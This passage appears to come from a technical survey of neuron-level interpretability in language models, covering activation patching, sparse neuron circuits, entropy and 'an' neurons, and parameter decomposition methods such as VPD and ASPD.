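Compensation is one reason effects measured separately may not add up. In the circuit that needs either A or B, removing either neuron alone has no effect, but if both are removed, the circuit no longer produces the answer. A researcher who tested the neurons only one at a time would conclude that neither matters.

Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, propose testing directly whether two parts of a model, A and B, interact by measuring B's effect with A unchanged and again with A changed. This takes four scores, including two from runs with A changed. Patching one part at a time generally doesn't provide all four. In 185 experiments on the attention outputs of three models, they examined an interaction they had predicted from how one part feeds the other. In 171 of these, the interaction was more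 than ten times as visible, in mean square, when they patched both parts together.

Interactions that single patches would miss may still be small. When Kadu and colleagues applied the test to two connected attention heads in GPT-2 small, changing the earlier head altered the later one's effect by a median of 2.6 per cent of its typical size, so a single measurement would have been a good guide in that case. They call the result exploratory, and it concerns heads, so it gives no reason to assume that neurons' effects are usually additive.

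### A circuit of about a hundred neurons

If single neurons have small effects and interact, changing many at once is a better test. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora and colleagues looked for circuits, small sets of parts that can produce a behaviour when the rest of the model carries no information about the prompt. Many researchers had thought neuron circuits would be too large to be useful, but Arora and colleagues suspected that earlier comparisons had used the wrong units. Those comparisons treated each entry of an MLP layer's output as a neuron, although each entry is a sum over all the layer's hidden units. Circuits made of hidden units were about 100 times smaller than circuits made of output entries.

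Arora and colleagues chose the neurons using RelP, a method they developed concurrently with Rezaei Jafari's group. A neuron's score is the difference between its activations on two prompts, multiplied by a modified gradient. They compute this gradient by treating the normalization factor, the attention weights, and the factor by which Swish scales its input as constants in the backward pass. The model is then linear except where gated neurons multiply two values.

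The method halves the gradient at each multiplication to avoid counting the activation twice. For example, if the scaled gate value is 2 and the input value is 3, the activation is 6. Multiplying each value by its gradient gives 2 × 3 and 3 × 2, which add up to 12. Halving the gradients brings the total back to 6. The method needs one backward pass. Integrated gradients, the more common alternative, needed ten because it averages the gradient at several points between the two activations.

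The behaviour was subject–verb agreement. The model sees a phrase such as "The secretaries near the cars" and has to prefer "have" to "has". Arora and colleagues used four sentence types, with 300 pairs of singular and plural prompts for choosing the neurons in each and 40 new pairs for testing them. They kept the highest-scoring neurons and set all the others to their mean activations. If m is the difference between the two verbs' logits, then

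faithfulness = (m with only the circuit − m with every neuron ablated) / (m in the full model − m with every neuron ablated)

This score has the same form as the restored share in patching, and a perfect circuit scores 1. A second test ablated the circuit and kept everything else. The same formula should then give 0, since otherwise neurons outside the circuit could produce the behaviour too. This test matters because other neurons can compensate for ablated ones. A circuit that omitted these backups might pass the first test but would fail the second.

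About a hundred neurons were enough to control the model's choice of verb, no more units than a circuit of autoencoder features needs. With about 200, both scores were nearly perfect. These counts treat the same neuron at different token positions as separate units, so the number of distinct neurons may be lower. However, the test replaced only MLP neurons, so attention could still carry information between tokens, and the neurons outside the circuit still supplied their average output. The circuit therefore accounts for how the MLP layers distinguish singular from plural in these sentences, but not for everything the model needs to produce a verb.

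Most of the individual contributions were small. For sentences like the one about secretaries, Arora and colleagues list neurons' estimated contributions to the logit difference, calculated with integrated gradients. The largest was 0.52, at the last token before the verb. Only about ten neurons at that position had estimates of 0.2 or more, and many in the list were below 0.05. At the subject noun, the largest was 0.15. Ablating one of these neurons might easily cause no visible change in the model's answer. The true/false neuron in Llama shows that a single neuron can matter far more, but current evidence doesn't show how common such neurons are.

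### From Dallas to Austin

A second experiment tested whether neurons carry the intermediate steps of reasoning. Arora and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct 50 questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" To answer "Austin", the model could first work out that the state is Texas. Researchers at Anthropic had used transcoder features to find such a step in another model.

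There was no corrupted prompt, so the method compared each activation with zero. Like zero ablation, this has the weakness that a neuron with a large constant output scores highly on every prompt, so Arora and colleagues excluded 12 neurons that were always active. For the Dallas question, they kept neurons responsible for at least 0.5 per cent of the combined logits of the five most likely tokens. Of the 257 that remained, they picked 23 with especially meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups: "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin".

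They then multiplied the activations in each group by a constant between −4 and 4. Changing any group except "state" changed the model's top answer in a way that fitted the group's name. When they suppressed the "Texas" neurons, for example, the model still named a state capital, but of a different state. This is good evidence that the model uses an intermediate step, because a direct association between Dallas and Austin would not explain it. It is weaker evidence about each neuron's exact role, because the researchers had chosen the neurons by their descriptions and picked one multiplier for each group, and multiplying an activation by −4 may produce a value that never occurs in ordinary text.

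Neuron 8079 in layer 23, part of the "say a capital" group, had a clear effect by itself. Its automatic description mentions the word "is" in statements about state capitals. Arora and colleagues multiplied its activation by values from 0 to 2 across the 50 questions, and in most cases they could change the top answer from the capital to the state, such as from "Austin" to "Texas".

Both experiments support studying plain neurons, because researchers can find small sets that control a behaviour without first training an autoencoder, whose features only approximate the model's activations. But a neuron that is useful for intervention may still be hard to describe. Neuron 12056 in layer 19 had the largest estimated effect at the subject noun, and the automatic description of its positive activations is "presence of the token 'podem'" (Portuguese for "they can"). It would be hard to guess the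 neuron's role in English agreement from that description. When Arora and colleagues read the passages that activate the neuron, they found plural subjects in English on the negative side and, less clearly, plural verb forms in Spanish and Portuguese on the positive side.

The connections are harder still to interpret. Arora and colleagues needed about 100,000 connections among the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons to reach a faithfulness of just over 80 per cent on subject–verb agreement. They acknowledge that even the neurons in a reasonably complete circuit are too many for a person to interpret easily, and that researchers need better ways to group and describe them.

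## Combining weight analysis with interventions on the same neuron

Researchers can start from a neuron's weights and run an intervention to test what the weights suggest, as in 2024 work on entropy neurons. They can also find an important neuron by intervention and then read its weights to learn how it works, as in 2023 work on a GPT-2 neuron for "an". Both are early studies of models that are now old, but each applied both methods to the same neurons.

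### From weights to an intervention: entropy neurons

Entropy measures how widely a model spreads its probability over the possible next tokens. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues described neurons in GPT-2's last layer with long output vectors that barely changed any token's score. Artificially raising these neurons' activations changed the entropy more than doing the same to other neurons, so the group named them entropy neurons. It was still unclear how they worked and what they did at their normal activations.

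Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, began with the weights. For each last-layer neuron, they calculated the cosine between its output vector and every token's unembedding vector, then took the variance:

LogitVar(w_out) = variance over all tokens t of (u_t · w_out) / (|u_t| |w_out|)

Adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so a neuron with a low variance has little direct effect on them. Training penalizes large weights, which should shrink a long vector that does nothing useful. Stolfo and colleagues therefore suspected that low-variance neurons with long vectors affected the output indirectly, and studied six of them in GPT-2 Small.

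They next looked at the directions in which these neurons write. For GPT-2 Small, a singular value decomposition of the unembedding matrix gives 768 perpendicular directions, each with a singular value that measures how much the matrix scales vectors along it. These values drop sharply to nearly zero at around the 755th, so writing along the last dozen directions, a near-null space, has almost no direct effect on the scores. A random vector would have about an eighth of its length in this space (√(12/768)), but the six entropy neurons write almost entirely within it.

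A vector in this space can still affect the scores through the final normalization. Suppose the stream has two entries, the unembedding matrix ignores the second, and normalization divides the stream by its length. Token A's logit is five times the first entry after normalization, and the only other token's logit is always zero. An entropy neuron adds (0, 4) to a stream of (3, 0):

| | Stream | Divided by | First entry afterwards | Probability of A |
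|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron active | (3, 4) | 5 | 0.6 | 95% |
| Neuron removed | (3, 0) | 3 | 1 | 99% |
| Neuron removed, divisor frozen | (3, 0) | 5 | 0.6 | 95% |

The neuron makes the model less confident without favouring either token, but vocabulary projection would score it zero for both. Based on the last row, we can test for an entropy neuron by freezing the divisor, which should remove the effect of ablating an entropy neuron but not the effect of ablating an ordinary one.

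Stolfo and colleagues ran this test on 25,600 tokens of web text. They replaced each neuron's activation with its mean and measured the change in loss, first with normalization working normally and then with its scale frozen. Freezing the scale made no significant difference for 100 randomly chosen neurons, but a large difference for the six entropy neurons. If an ablation changes the loss by 0.05 normally and by 0.01 with the scale frozen, normalization accounts for 80 per cent of the effect. The share was roughly 80 per cent for entropy neurons in GPT-2 Small, Llama-2-7B and Phi-2, but only 30 to 40 per cent in the Pythia and Gemma models, even though neurons in all of these models write to a near-null space.

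The experiments also showed that the strongest of the six neurons, neuron 2378 in layer 11, slightly raises the loss when the model's prediction is right and lowers it when the model is confidently wrong. In one passage, the model predicted "otherapy" after "Mes", but the writer had misspelled the word as "Mesotheraphy". The neuron was active at that point and reduced the loss from the wrong prediction.

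Repeated text also activates neuron 2378. Stolfo and colleagues gave the model 100 tokens followed by the same 100 tokens again, which makes the second half easy to predict. When they stopped the neuron's activation from rising above its first-half average, entropy in the second half fell by up to 70 per cent. The activation was driven by induction heads, which are attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it. Disabling three of these heads brought the neuron's activation close to its first-half level.

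Ablating two of the other neurons had the opposite effect, slightly raising the entropy. This can happen in the toy example if the stream is (3, −4) before the neuron adds (0, 4). The neuron then shortens the stream from 5 to 3 and makes the model more confident. Its output vector is the same in both cases, so we can tell from the weights that the neuron can change confidence, but not in which direction.

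Token frequency neurons, a second kind in the study, are even easier to misread. They change each token's logit in proportion to the logarithm of its frequency. Neuron 417 in layer 23 of Pythia-410M suppresses common tokens and promotes rare ones. Ablation showed that its activity moves the model's predictions closer to the overall frequencies of tokens, though we might expect the opposite. Stolfo and colleagues' explanation is that the model otherwise predicts common tokens even more often than their frequency justifies.

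### Later evidence on entropy neurons

In the strongest later test, *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned GPT-2 models to work with a fixed divisor in place of normalization. In GPT-2 Medium, the same three neurons met the weight criteria for entropy neurons before and after the change. Replacing any of the three with its mean activation raised the loss in the original model but had no effect in the modified one. The effect was smaller but still present in a control model that had the same amount of fine-tuning and kept standard normalization, so fine-tuning may explain part of the change. Still, the result shows that a neuron can meet the weight criteria for a role it no longer has.

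Normalization also distorts direct logit attribution for other parts of a model. For attention heads in GPT-2 Small, Baroni and colleagues compared the usual calculation, which holds the normalization divisor fixed, with the direct effect of removing each head's output. The average error was about half the size of the average effect, though the error should often be smaller for a single neuron.

Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2025), in *Context Copying Modulation*, found that entropy neurons also affect how models use their prompts. They gave models false statements, such as that Paris is the capital of Italy, then had them complete the same sentence. They replaced the activations of 12 entropy neurons in Phi-1.5 with averages, and did the same for 100 random sets of 12 neurons. Replacing the entropy neurons' activations changed the source of the answer more often than about 99 per cent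 of the random replacements did, but the changes were rare. Of the answers that had followed the model's own knowledge, 0.4 per cent switched to the false statement, against 0.2 per cent for random sets. Of those that had matched neither source, 2.5 per cent switched, against 0.3 per cent.

Tighidet and colleagues also found that one of the original weight criteria does not hold in every model. In Llama-3-8B, the neurons that write mostly to the near-null space have shorter output vectors than other neurons, not longer ones. A neuron with a short output vector needs a large activation to change the residual stream's length much, and we can only tell whether it has one by recording its activations.

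*INTRYGUE* (Kuleshova, Volodichev et al., 2026) extended the test to question answering from supplied documents. Ablating 30 entropy neurons consistently lowered the entropy of the answers, while ablating 50 random neurons from the same layer barely changed it. Disabling induction heads reduced the entropy neurons' activations, as in the experiment with repeated text. The control is only partly convincing because the random neurons were not matched for how much they normally write to the residual stream.

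*How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) used only weights to compare entropy neurons in models before and after the additional training that turns them into assistants. Both versions had mostly the same entropy neurons, with similar output weights, so the paper suggests that these neurons cannot explain the change in the models' confidence. But the same neurons could fire more or less often after training, since the layers before them have changed. Ruling that out would require recording the neurons' activations or ablating them in both versions.

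Reading from or writing to the near-null space does not guarantee an effect on entropy. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) examined sparse autoencoder features whose reading weights lie in that space. Some changed the entropy far more than random features did, and others had almost no effect when ablated. Even for neurons with a confirmed effect, the evidence concerns how a model adjusts its output. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) points out that this does not explain how a model computes its confidence while it generates an answer.

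### From an intervention to weights: the "an" neuron

Miller and Neo (2023), in *We Found An Neuron in GPT-2*, started with a behaviour, the choice between "a" and "an". A model has to make this choice before it produces the next word, so it needs some information about that word. Given a prompt about picking fruit that ended "I climbed up the apple tree and picked", GPT-2 Large gave "an" a probability of 64 per cent. Replacing "apple" with "lemon" made the model prefer "a".

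They copied activations from the apple run into the lemon run and measured how much of the difference between the logits of "an" and "a" this restored. Patching the whole MLP layer 31 restored 49 per cent. When they patched the layer's neurons one at a time, neuron 892 alone restored 50 per cent, so the other neurons had no net benefit for this pair of prompts.

Patching did not show how the neuron produced this effect. It could have raised the score of "an", lowered that of "a", or written something that a later layer used. The output weights support the first explanation. The neuron's output vector had a higher dot product with "an" than with any other token, and no other neuron in the model had a higher dot product with "an". The neuron may also act through the four layers that follow, but the direct path is enough to explain why it promotes the word.

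Miller and Neo also ran the model on about 10 million tokens of varied text. The model's top prediction was "an" more often at higher activations of the neuron, and always at the highest. But the model made that prediction only about 1,500 times, while "an" occurred about 12,000 times in the text. The neuron's activation was therefore a good indicator of what the model would predict, but it could not have reliably indicated every "an" in the text.

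They then tried the reverse order, using weights to find more neurons like it. A neuron in layer 28 had an output vector that matched "though" unusually well, but its activation was a poor guide to when the model predicted "though", because it also promoted "however". They then searched more strictly, for pairs in which the neuron and the token were each other's best match. In the five clearest pairs, the neuron's activation was strongly correlated with the model's prediction of the token. Miller and Neo were careful not to generalize from these five, noting that attention heads or groups of weaker neurons could predict a token, and that later layers could cancel a neuron's output.

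The patching experiment has a more basic limit, because it used one pair of prompts and only copied clean activations into a corrupted run. It showed that the neuron could restore much of the preference for "an", but not that the neuron was necessary for it. Other neurons might have compensated if it had been removed, as they did in the Llama circuit that Shilov and colleagues studied. Neo, with Cohen and Barez, later explained what activates such neurons by tracing the attention heads that feed them.

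### A procedure for one neuron

Together, the two cases suggest a procedure that would work for any neuron:

1. Read the weights. Project all the neuron's vectors onto the vocabulary, compare them with one another, and check how much of the output vector lies in the near-null space.
2. State a prediction that could fail, including the kind of text that should activate the neuron, the sign of the activation, and the effect on the output.
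3. Record activations on a large body of text. For a gated neuron, keep a separate record for each of the four combinations of gate and input signs, including moderate values.
4. Ablate or patch the neuron on prompts where it fires, and compare it with neurons from the same layer that write about as much.
5. Repeat the recording and the intervention on a second, different body of text.

The "again" neuron in OLMo-7B shows why researchers have to make their prediction from the weights before they see the recordings. A researcher who had seen Gerstner and Schütze's recordings first could easily have found an interpretation of the weights that fitted them, and would not have noticed that a prediction from the weights alone had the wrong sign.

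A suitable prediction for step 4 is that the neuron helps the model predict "again" after words like "once". Suppose its activation there is 1.0, its average over all text is −0.5, and its fixed factor for "again" is 0.4. Ignoring normalization, replacing the activation with zero would lower the logit by 0.4, and replacing it with the average would lower it by 0.6. The change in the logit is almost certain in advance because the neuron is in the last layer, so no later layer can compensate. The intervention therefore mainly tests whether this change makes the model's predictions noticeably worse.

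The possible results call for different conclusions:

| Result | What it would mean | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| The neuron fires on other text, or with the other sign | The weights gave a wrong idea of the inputs, though the output direction still stands | Revise the prediction and test it on new text |
| It fires as predicted and ablation has the predicted effect | The description holds for this text | Try a second body of text |
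| It fires as predicted but ablation changes little | Other parts compensate, later layers cancel its output, or its effect is small | Ablate related neurons together |
| Ablation has a different effect from the one predicted | The neuron acts through later layers or normalization | Freeze the normalization scale, then the later layers |
| The result fails on the second text | The description was tied to the first text | Limit the claim to that kind of text |

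No single method covers all four questions about a neuron from the start of the report, as the next table shows.

| Question | What the weights offer | What running the model adds |
|---|---|---|
| What can activate it? | The exact activation for any given input vector, and lists of matching tokens | Activating passages, and tests on sentences written to fit or nearly fit a description |
| What does it write? | The output direction and its direct effect on each token, up to sign and size | Recorded activations for sign and size, and ablation with a frozen scale for effects through normalization |
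| When does it fire on real text? | At best a rough guess | Recorded activations on several bodies of text, with probes to test for particular properties |
| What depends on it? | A list of possible direct connections | Ablation and patching, of the neuron alone and together with others |

### Testing whether enrichment neurons enrich concepts

Gerstner and Schütze propose that conditional enrichment neurons help a model gather information about a subject, such as "Dublin" for "Ireland". Their proposal needs this kind of test, but as of December 2026, no one appears to have published results from the ablation experiments they planned. The nearest evidence is Dam and Gopalakrishnan's work on closed gates, which measured how layers counteract one another's output, not whether the model recalls facts.

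A test could use short prompts such as "The capital of Ireland is". In the layers where conditional enrichment neurons are most common, the researcher would replace their activations at the last token of the subject with their average values. The researcher would then measure how many tokens related to the subject appear when the residual stream at that position is projected onto the vocabulary some layers later, and how often the model still gives the right answer. Both measurements are needed because projection is unreliable in early layers, so a fall in related tokens alone would be weak evidence.

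Choosing a control is harder than running the ablation. The class is so large that ablating the same number of neurons of any kind would probably damage recall. The control neurons should come from the same layers, have outputs of about the same size at the same positions, and raise the loss on ordinary text by the same amount when ablated. They should not include neurons that narrowly missed the threshold for the class.

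Kong et al. (2026) provide a model for such a control in *Negative Pre-Activations Differentiate Syntax*. They ablated a small group of neurons only when the value entering the activation function was negative, and compared this with a control ablation that did the same damage to the model's general predictions. The first ablation harmed grammar more, while the control did more harm on tests unrelated to grammar. A difference in overall strength therefore cannot explain both results.

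Separating the signs matters for enrichment neurons too, because they remove what they read when their gates are closed. Ablating both states together could therefore cancel out a real effect. If ablating only the open-gate activations reduced recall from 80 to 50 per cent, and the matched control reduced it only to 70, that would be good evidence for the claim. Equal falls would suggest that the class has no special role in recall. If neither group had much effect, compensation could explain the result, and the researcher would have to ablate larger groups across several layers before rejecting the claim.

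Even a clear fall would not show that the neurons add new information, because they might only strengthen what is already there. A researcher could distinguish these possibilities by splitting w_out into a part along w_in and a part at right angles to it, then removing each in turn. If w_in and w_out have a cosine of 0.6 and w_out has length 1, the two parts have lengths 0.6 and 0.8 respectively. If the model lost "Dublin" mainly when the part along w_in was missing, the neurons would be amplifying "Ireland", and later layers would be supplying the capital. If it lost "Dublin" mainly when the other part was missing, the neurons would be adding something they had not read, which Gerstner and Schütze call enrichment.

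## Decomposing weight matrices with the help of activations

A neuron's weights may be hard to interpret because they leave out the inputs, or because the neuron is the wrong unit to study. A better unit could solve only the second problem. If each unit carried a single concept, its token list would be easier to read, but the weights would still not show when the unit was active. Parameter decomposition replaces neurons with parts of the weight matrices that an algorithm learns to separate, so it can be used to test how much a change of unit helps.

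### The case for studying parameters

*Activation space interpretability may be doomed*, a forum post from the AI safety organization Apollo Research, argues that methods such as sparse autoencoders find features of the activations rather than of the model. Activations carry patterns from the data whether or not the model uses them.

In one of the post's examples, a model represents blue squares, red squares, blue circles and red circles, and its later layers read colour and shape separately. A sparse autoencoder is trained to keep the number of active features low, so it would learn a feature for each combination, which takes one active feature per object instead of the two needed for colour and shape. The model never uses these combinations as units. In another example, ten ReLU neurons together approximate x², and the next matrix reads only one direction in their ten-dimensional activation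 space. Nothing in the activations marks that direction as special, so a researcher has to look at the output weights to find it.

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) argues that a transcoder may produce similar outputs to the layer it imitates through a different computation, because it is a different kind of function. This makes it hard to use the transcoder to predict how the model will behave on other text, or to work out how to change the model's behaviour by editing its weights. The paper argues that parts of the model's own parameters avoid this problem, because any combination of them is a set of weights that the original architecture could have.

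A reader of the forum post objected that we can't judge safety from weights unless we know what inputs they act on. Someone could know every weight of a classifier that separates A from B, but they couldn't tell whether it was safe without knowing what A and B are. The same weights might be safe on one problem and unsafe on another. The reader granted that the weights of a model that works well must contain some information about its training data, but only as much as helps with its task.

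In another exchange, a commenter pointed out that a researcher could notice the separate colour and shape structure from the activations alone. Someone defending the post replied that this would not show whether the model uses that structure, but conceded that the post's case was "not a knockdown argument". The two were discussing different gaps. A researcher can learn from activations what a model represents without learning which parameters use it. Studying the parameters can show how the model would treat any input, but leaves open which inputs it gets.

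### One matrix, many decompositions

Any weight matrix is a sum of rank-one matrices, which are its simplest parts and are written u vᵀ. Given an input x, a rank-one matrix computes the dot product v · x and multiplies u by the result, so it has one reading vector, v, and one writing vector, u, like a neuron without an activation function. One way to split an MLP layer's output matrix is by neuron, so that each part reads a single neuron's activation and writes that neuron's w_out.

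There are infinitely many other ways. Take the matrix that leaves every two-dimensional vector unchanged. We can split it along the axes, with one part that copies the first entry and another that copies the second. We can also split it along the diagonals, into ½(1, 1)(1, 1)ᵀ and ½(1, −1)(1, −1)ᵀ. Both pairs add up to exactly the same matrix, but they divide the work differently:

| Input | Outputs of the two axis parts | Outputs of the two diagonal parts |
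|---|---|---|
| (3, 3) | (3, 0) and (0, 3) | (3, 3) and (0, 0) |
| (3, −3) | (3, 0) and (0, −3) | (0, 0) and (3, −3) |
| (2, 0) | (2, 0) and (0, 0) | (1, 1) and (1, −1) |

The diagonal split needs only one part per input if the inputs lie along the diagonals, and the axis split needs only one if they lie along the axes. The matrix is the same in both cases, so it is impossible to tell from the weights alone which split matches how the model uses it.

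A researcher could still choose a decomposition by a rule that needs no text. Singular value decomposition picks perpendicular directions according to how much the matrix stretches them, but in this example the matrix stretches every direction equally, so the rule can't distinguish between them. ROTATE, which splits a single neuron without data, selects directions that affect few tokens. Such rules may find useful parts, but whether the model uses those parts separately depends on its inputs.

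### Adversarial parameter decomposition

Bushnaq and colleagues, half of them at the interpretability company Goodfire, choose among decompositions by looking for parts that the model can do without on most inputs. Two earlier methods, attribution-based and stochastic parameter decomposition (APD and SPD), introduced this idea, mainly on toy models. The new method, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), builds on SPD and trains its parts as follows:

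1. It writes each weight matrix as a sum of rank-one parts plus a remainder, and a penalty keeps the remainder small. There can be more parts than the matrix has rows or columns, which leaves room for superposition.
2. A separate network reads the model's activations and gives every part a score g between 0 and 1 at each token. A score of 1 means that the model needs the part there, and 0 means that it does not. Another penalty pushes the scores down.
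3. The method multiplies each part by a number between its score and 1, then runs the model with the altered weights. A part with a score of 1 stays as it is, while a part with a score of 0 can be fully on, fully off or anything in between. The remainder can also take any value between off and on.
4. Training adjusts the parts and the scores so that the altered model's predictions stay close to the original ones, as measured by KL divergence.

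In step 3, the method draws some of the multipliers at random and chooses others by gradient ascent to make the KL divergence as large as possible. This adversarial choice is the main difference from SPD. Suppose that 100 parts all have a score of 0, and that when fully on, 50 of them each add 0.1 to a token's logit and the other 50 each subtract 0.1. With random multipliers, the effects mostly cancel, and the logit typically moves by about 0.3. An adversary can move it by 5 by turning on the 50 that add and turning off the 50 that subtract.

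Switching off all the low-scoring parts together would be a much weaker test. If one part adds 5 to a logit and another subtracts 5, removing both changes nothing, so both would look unnecessary. VPD has to count both as needed, because removing either one alone would change the prediction. Bushnaq and colleagues also describe a decomposition that would pass the weaker test while revealing nothing about the model. It has one part for each training example, which gives the right output on that example while all the other parts are off. This lookup table fails once the other parts can be switched back on.

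A rank-one part can still combine two mechanisms, for example if they write the same vector but read different ones on different texts. The method therefore adds a penalty that grows slightly faster than the number of tokens on which the model needs a part. Ignoring a scaling factor, the penalty is 2 × log₂ 3, or about 3.2, for one part needed on two tokens, and 2 in total for two parts needed on one token each. This favors splitting the part, but splitting doesn't always happen. Bushnaq and colleagues saw signs that some parts were involved in two unrelated computations, one when v · x was strongly positive and the other when it was strongly negative.

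VPD is parameter-based but not weight-only, because it runs the model on text at every training step, both to compute the scores and to measure the damage. Different text could favour different parts, as the diagonal and axis inputs did in the example.

### What VPD found in a small model

Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD to a language model with four layers, 67 million parameters and ungated neurons. They decomposed all 24 of its attention and MLP matrices, but not the embeddings. About 10,000 of the 38,912 parts they allowed ended up in use, and the model needed an average of 205 of them at each token.

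How well these parts reproduce the model depends on which ones stay on. The original model's loss was 2.71. The decomposed model's loss was 2.72 with every part on, 2.84 with random multipliers, and 2.94 with only the parts whose score was above zero. The difference between 2.71 and 2.94 is small but represents a lot of training, since the original model had already reached 2.94 after about 12 per cent of its training compute.

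The decomposition was much less robust to adversarial ablation. The KL divergence from the original predictions was 0.83 after 20 steps of searching for damaging multipliers, 3.8 after 80 steps, and 40 after 320. Ablating some combinations of supposedly unnecessary parts therefore severely damages the model's output. Bushnaq and colleagues think a better decomposition could resist more of these attacks, but they do not aim for complete robustness, because an adversary can combine many tiny effects that would never combine this way in practice, like those of the 100 parts in the example. They do not know how much robustness is enough.

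When each method had its standard training, VPD reproduced the model better than transcoders did for a given number of active units. This advantage disappeared when the training objectives were matched, although VPD depended less on being tested under the conditions it was trained for. VPD's parts also stayed stable as the limit on their number rose from half to four times the original. The number in use remained at 6,500 to 7,000 by a stricter count, while transcoders kept splitting their features into narrower ones.

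One experiment examined how the model closes an angle bracket. After "< u , v", the model gave ">" a probability of 0.547. Removing one part from the layer 3 MLP output matrix lowered this to 0.158, removing one from layer 2 lowered it to 0.243, and removing both lowered it to 0.046. A circuit of only 14 parts predicted the bracket correctly when all the other parts were off, but it failed completely when an adversary could turn some of them back on, so it would have been a misleading explanation.

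The researchers also edited the model by hand. They found a part in layer 2 that the model needs mainly on the first character of emoticons, such as the colon in ":)", and replaced its writing vector so that the model would predict "o", as in a surprised face. They had to use the negative of the unembedding vector of "o", because the part's dot product with the stream is negative where the model needs it, and a positive vector would have made "o" less likely. They learned this sign from activations, as Gerstner and Schütze had to do for the "again" neuron. Bushnaq and colleagues also admit that they "cheat slightly" in their otherwise weight-only measure of how strongly attention parts interact, by importing the usual sign of each part's activation.

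The edit worked, but the conventional method of training a small addition to the same matrix, using 947 examples, raised the probability of "o" with fewer side effects. With only ten examples, the trained addition had fewer side effects than the edit near emoticons but more in other text. The researchers chose emoticons for the edit because the model seemed to have a few parts devoted to them, so most behaviours would probably be harder to edit this way.

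VPD also leaves neurons in the explanation. It decomposes the matrices on both sides of the hidden units, but the activation function still acts on each unit separately. Its circuits show how strongly one part influences another without giving the function that connects them. To complete the explanation, researchers would have to work out how the parts combine inside the neurons, which Bushnaq and colleagues have only begun to study.

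### Letting activation features choose the parts

Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, choose among decompositions more directly. Their method, activation-supported parameter decomposition (ASPD), ties every part of a weight matrix to one feature of the activations. The features come from a sparse autoencoder trained on the residual stream at the same time, and part c is on only when feature c is active. The method then adds up the parts that are on:

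ŷ = sum over active features c of (v_c · x) u_c

Training makes ŷ match the matrix's real output, Wx, while the features have to reconstruct the residual stream. In the earlier example, if the autoencoder found features along (1, 1) and (1, −1), turning on one part at a time would favour the diagonal split, because the axis split would leave out half of the output on each input.

ASPD takes less computation than VPD because it checks only the output of the matrix it is decomposing, while VPD evaluates parts by the model's final predictions and so has to run all the later layers. VPD also requires the parts to add up to the original matrix and to be removable in any combination. ASPD drops both requirements. Cao and colleagues tried adding them and found mixed or negative effects. Without them, though, ASPD has less protection against parts that reproduce the matrix's output on the training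 text but do not match how it works.

The experiments tested one matrix in each of three models: an MLP input matrix in GPT-2 small, an MLP output matrix in Gemma-2-2B and an attention output matrix in Qwen-3-8B. In the intruder test, a language model received four passages on which one part was active and a fifth taken from a different part, and had to pick the odd one out. Random guessing would score 0.2.

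| Method | GPT-2 small | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASPD | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.57 |
| Transcoder, treated as a decomposition | 0.54 | 0.29 | 0.60 |
| VPD | 0.37 | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| VPD, also trained to match the matrix's output | 0.43 | 0.25 | 0.24 |

VPD's parts were no more coherent than chance in Gemma, and many of them were active on the same tokens. The average overlap between two parts' tokens was 0.44, compared with 0.03 for ASPD. But Cao and colleagues trained the VPD versions themselves, on a single matrix in each model, whereas Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed the whole of a smaller model. There, VPD's parts did about as well on an intruder test as features from ordinary transcoders, once the researchers ignored scores below 0.1. Cao and colleagues tried the same cut-off, and VPD still scored near chance in the two larger models. These results are good evidence that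 VPD does not yet transfer easily to larger models, but they do not show that it cannot.

The high ASPD scores are also partly to be expected, because a part is active exactly when its autoencoder feature is active, and sparse autoencoders tend to learn features that activate on passages with something in common. The intruder test therefore measures the features more than the weights attached to them. On Qwen, the transcoder scored slightly higher than ASPD, with overlapping margins of error.

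Two other tests did examine the weights, using a separate autoencoder trained on the matrix's output. In the first, a language model judged whether each part was active in similar contexts to the output feature it affected most. ASPD's parts matched their features better than random pairs did in all three models, though only slightly in Gemma. The second test involved deleting the parts that most affected a chosen feature. In Qwen, deleting ASPD's parts was 6.7 times as well targeted as deleting random parts, while VPD's edits were no better than random. Even so, the edits were far from precise. By the paper's measure, the change in the chosen feature was only about 5 per cent as large as the change in other features.

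Cao and colleagues also decomposed all 72 attention and MLP matrices of GPT-2 small, using 442,368 parts. To find connections, they multiplied u · v, the match between what one part writes and another reads, by the first part's average contribution while the second is active. Anthropic's researchers applied the same correction for unused connections to transcoder features. In the layer 7 MLP, a part active in text mentioning NBC, ABC or Fox connected strongly to one active in news-related text in general. For the indirect-object task, they traced connections between attention heads that earlier researchers had identified. Deleting one query part and one key part greatly weakened the attention pattern of a head that helps the model avoid the repeated name.

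The forum post's objection also applies to ASPD. If the autoencoder learns a feature for "blue square" when the model uses colour and shape separately, ASPD will attach a piece of the matrix to "blue square". Checking that the pieces reproduce the matrix's output might not reveal the mistake, because four specialized pieces can produce the same output as two general ones. VPD's stricter ablations are meant to prevent this, but so far they have worked well only in a small model.

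### Does the neuron need replacing?

Bushnaq and colleagues started from the view that neurons often do not correspond to single, interpretable computations. Several researchers disputed that view in late 2026. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata treated a neuron's positive and negative activations as separate "poles" and estimated that about 90 per cent of the poles in Qwen3-32B have one main job. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis, and the estimate depends on how many weak activations are included and what counts as one job. For example, we could say that the "John" neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct has one job (adding "John") or two (adding it for a password cracker and for a Gospel).

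Shone and Dunlap avoid part of this problem by looking at what a neuron contributes on a given occasion. They found that it adds two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases they sampled. A neuron could add only one concept at a time and still be polysemantic, by adding different concepts on different prompts. Its weights would then contain both concepts, and only the activation and its context would show which one it was adding.

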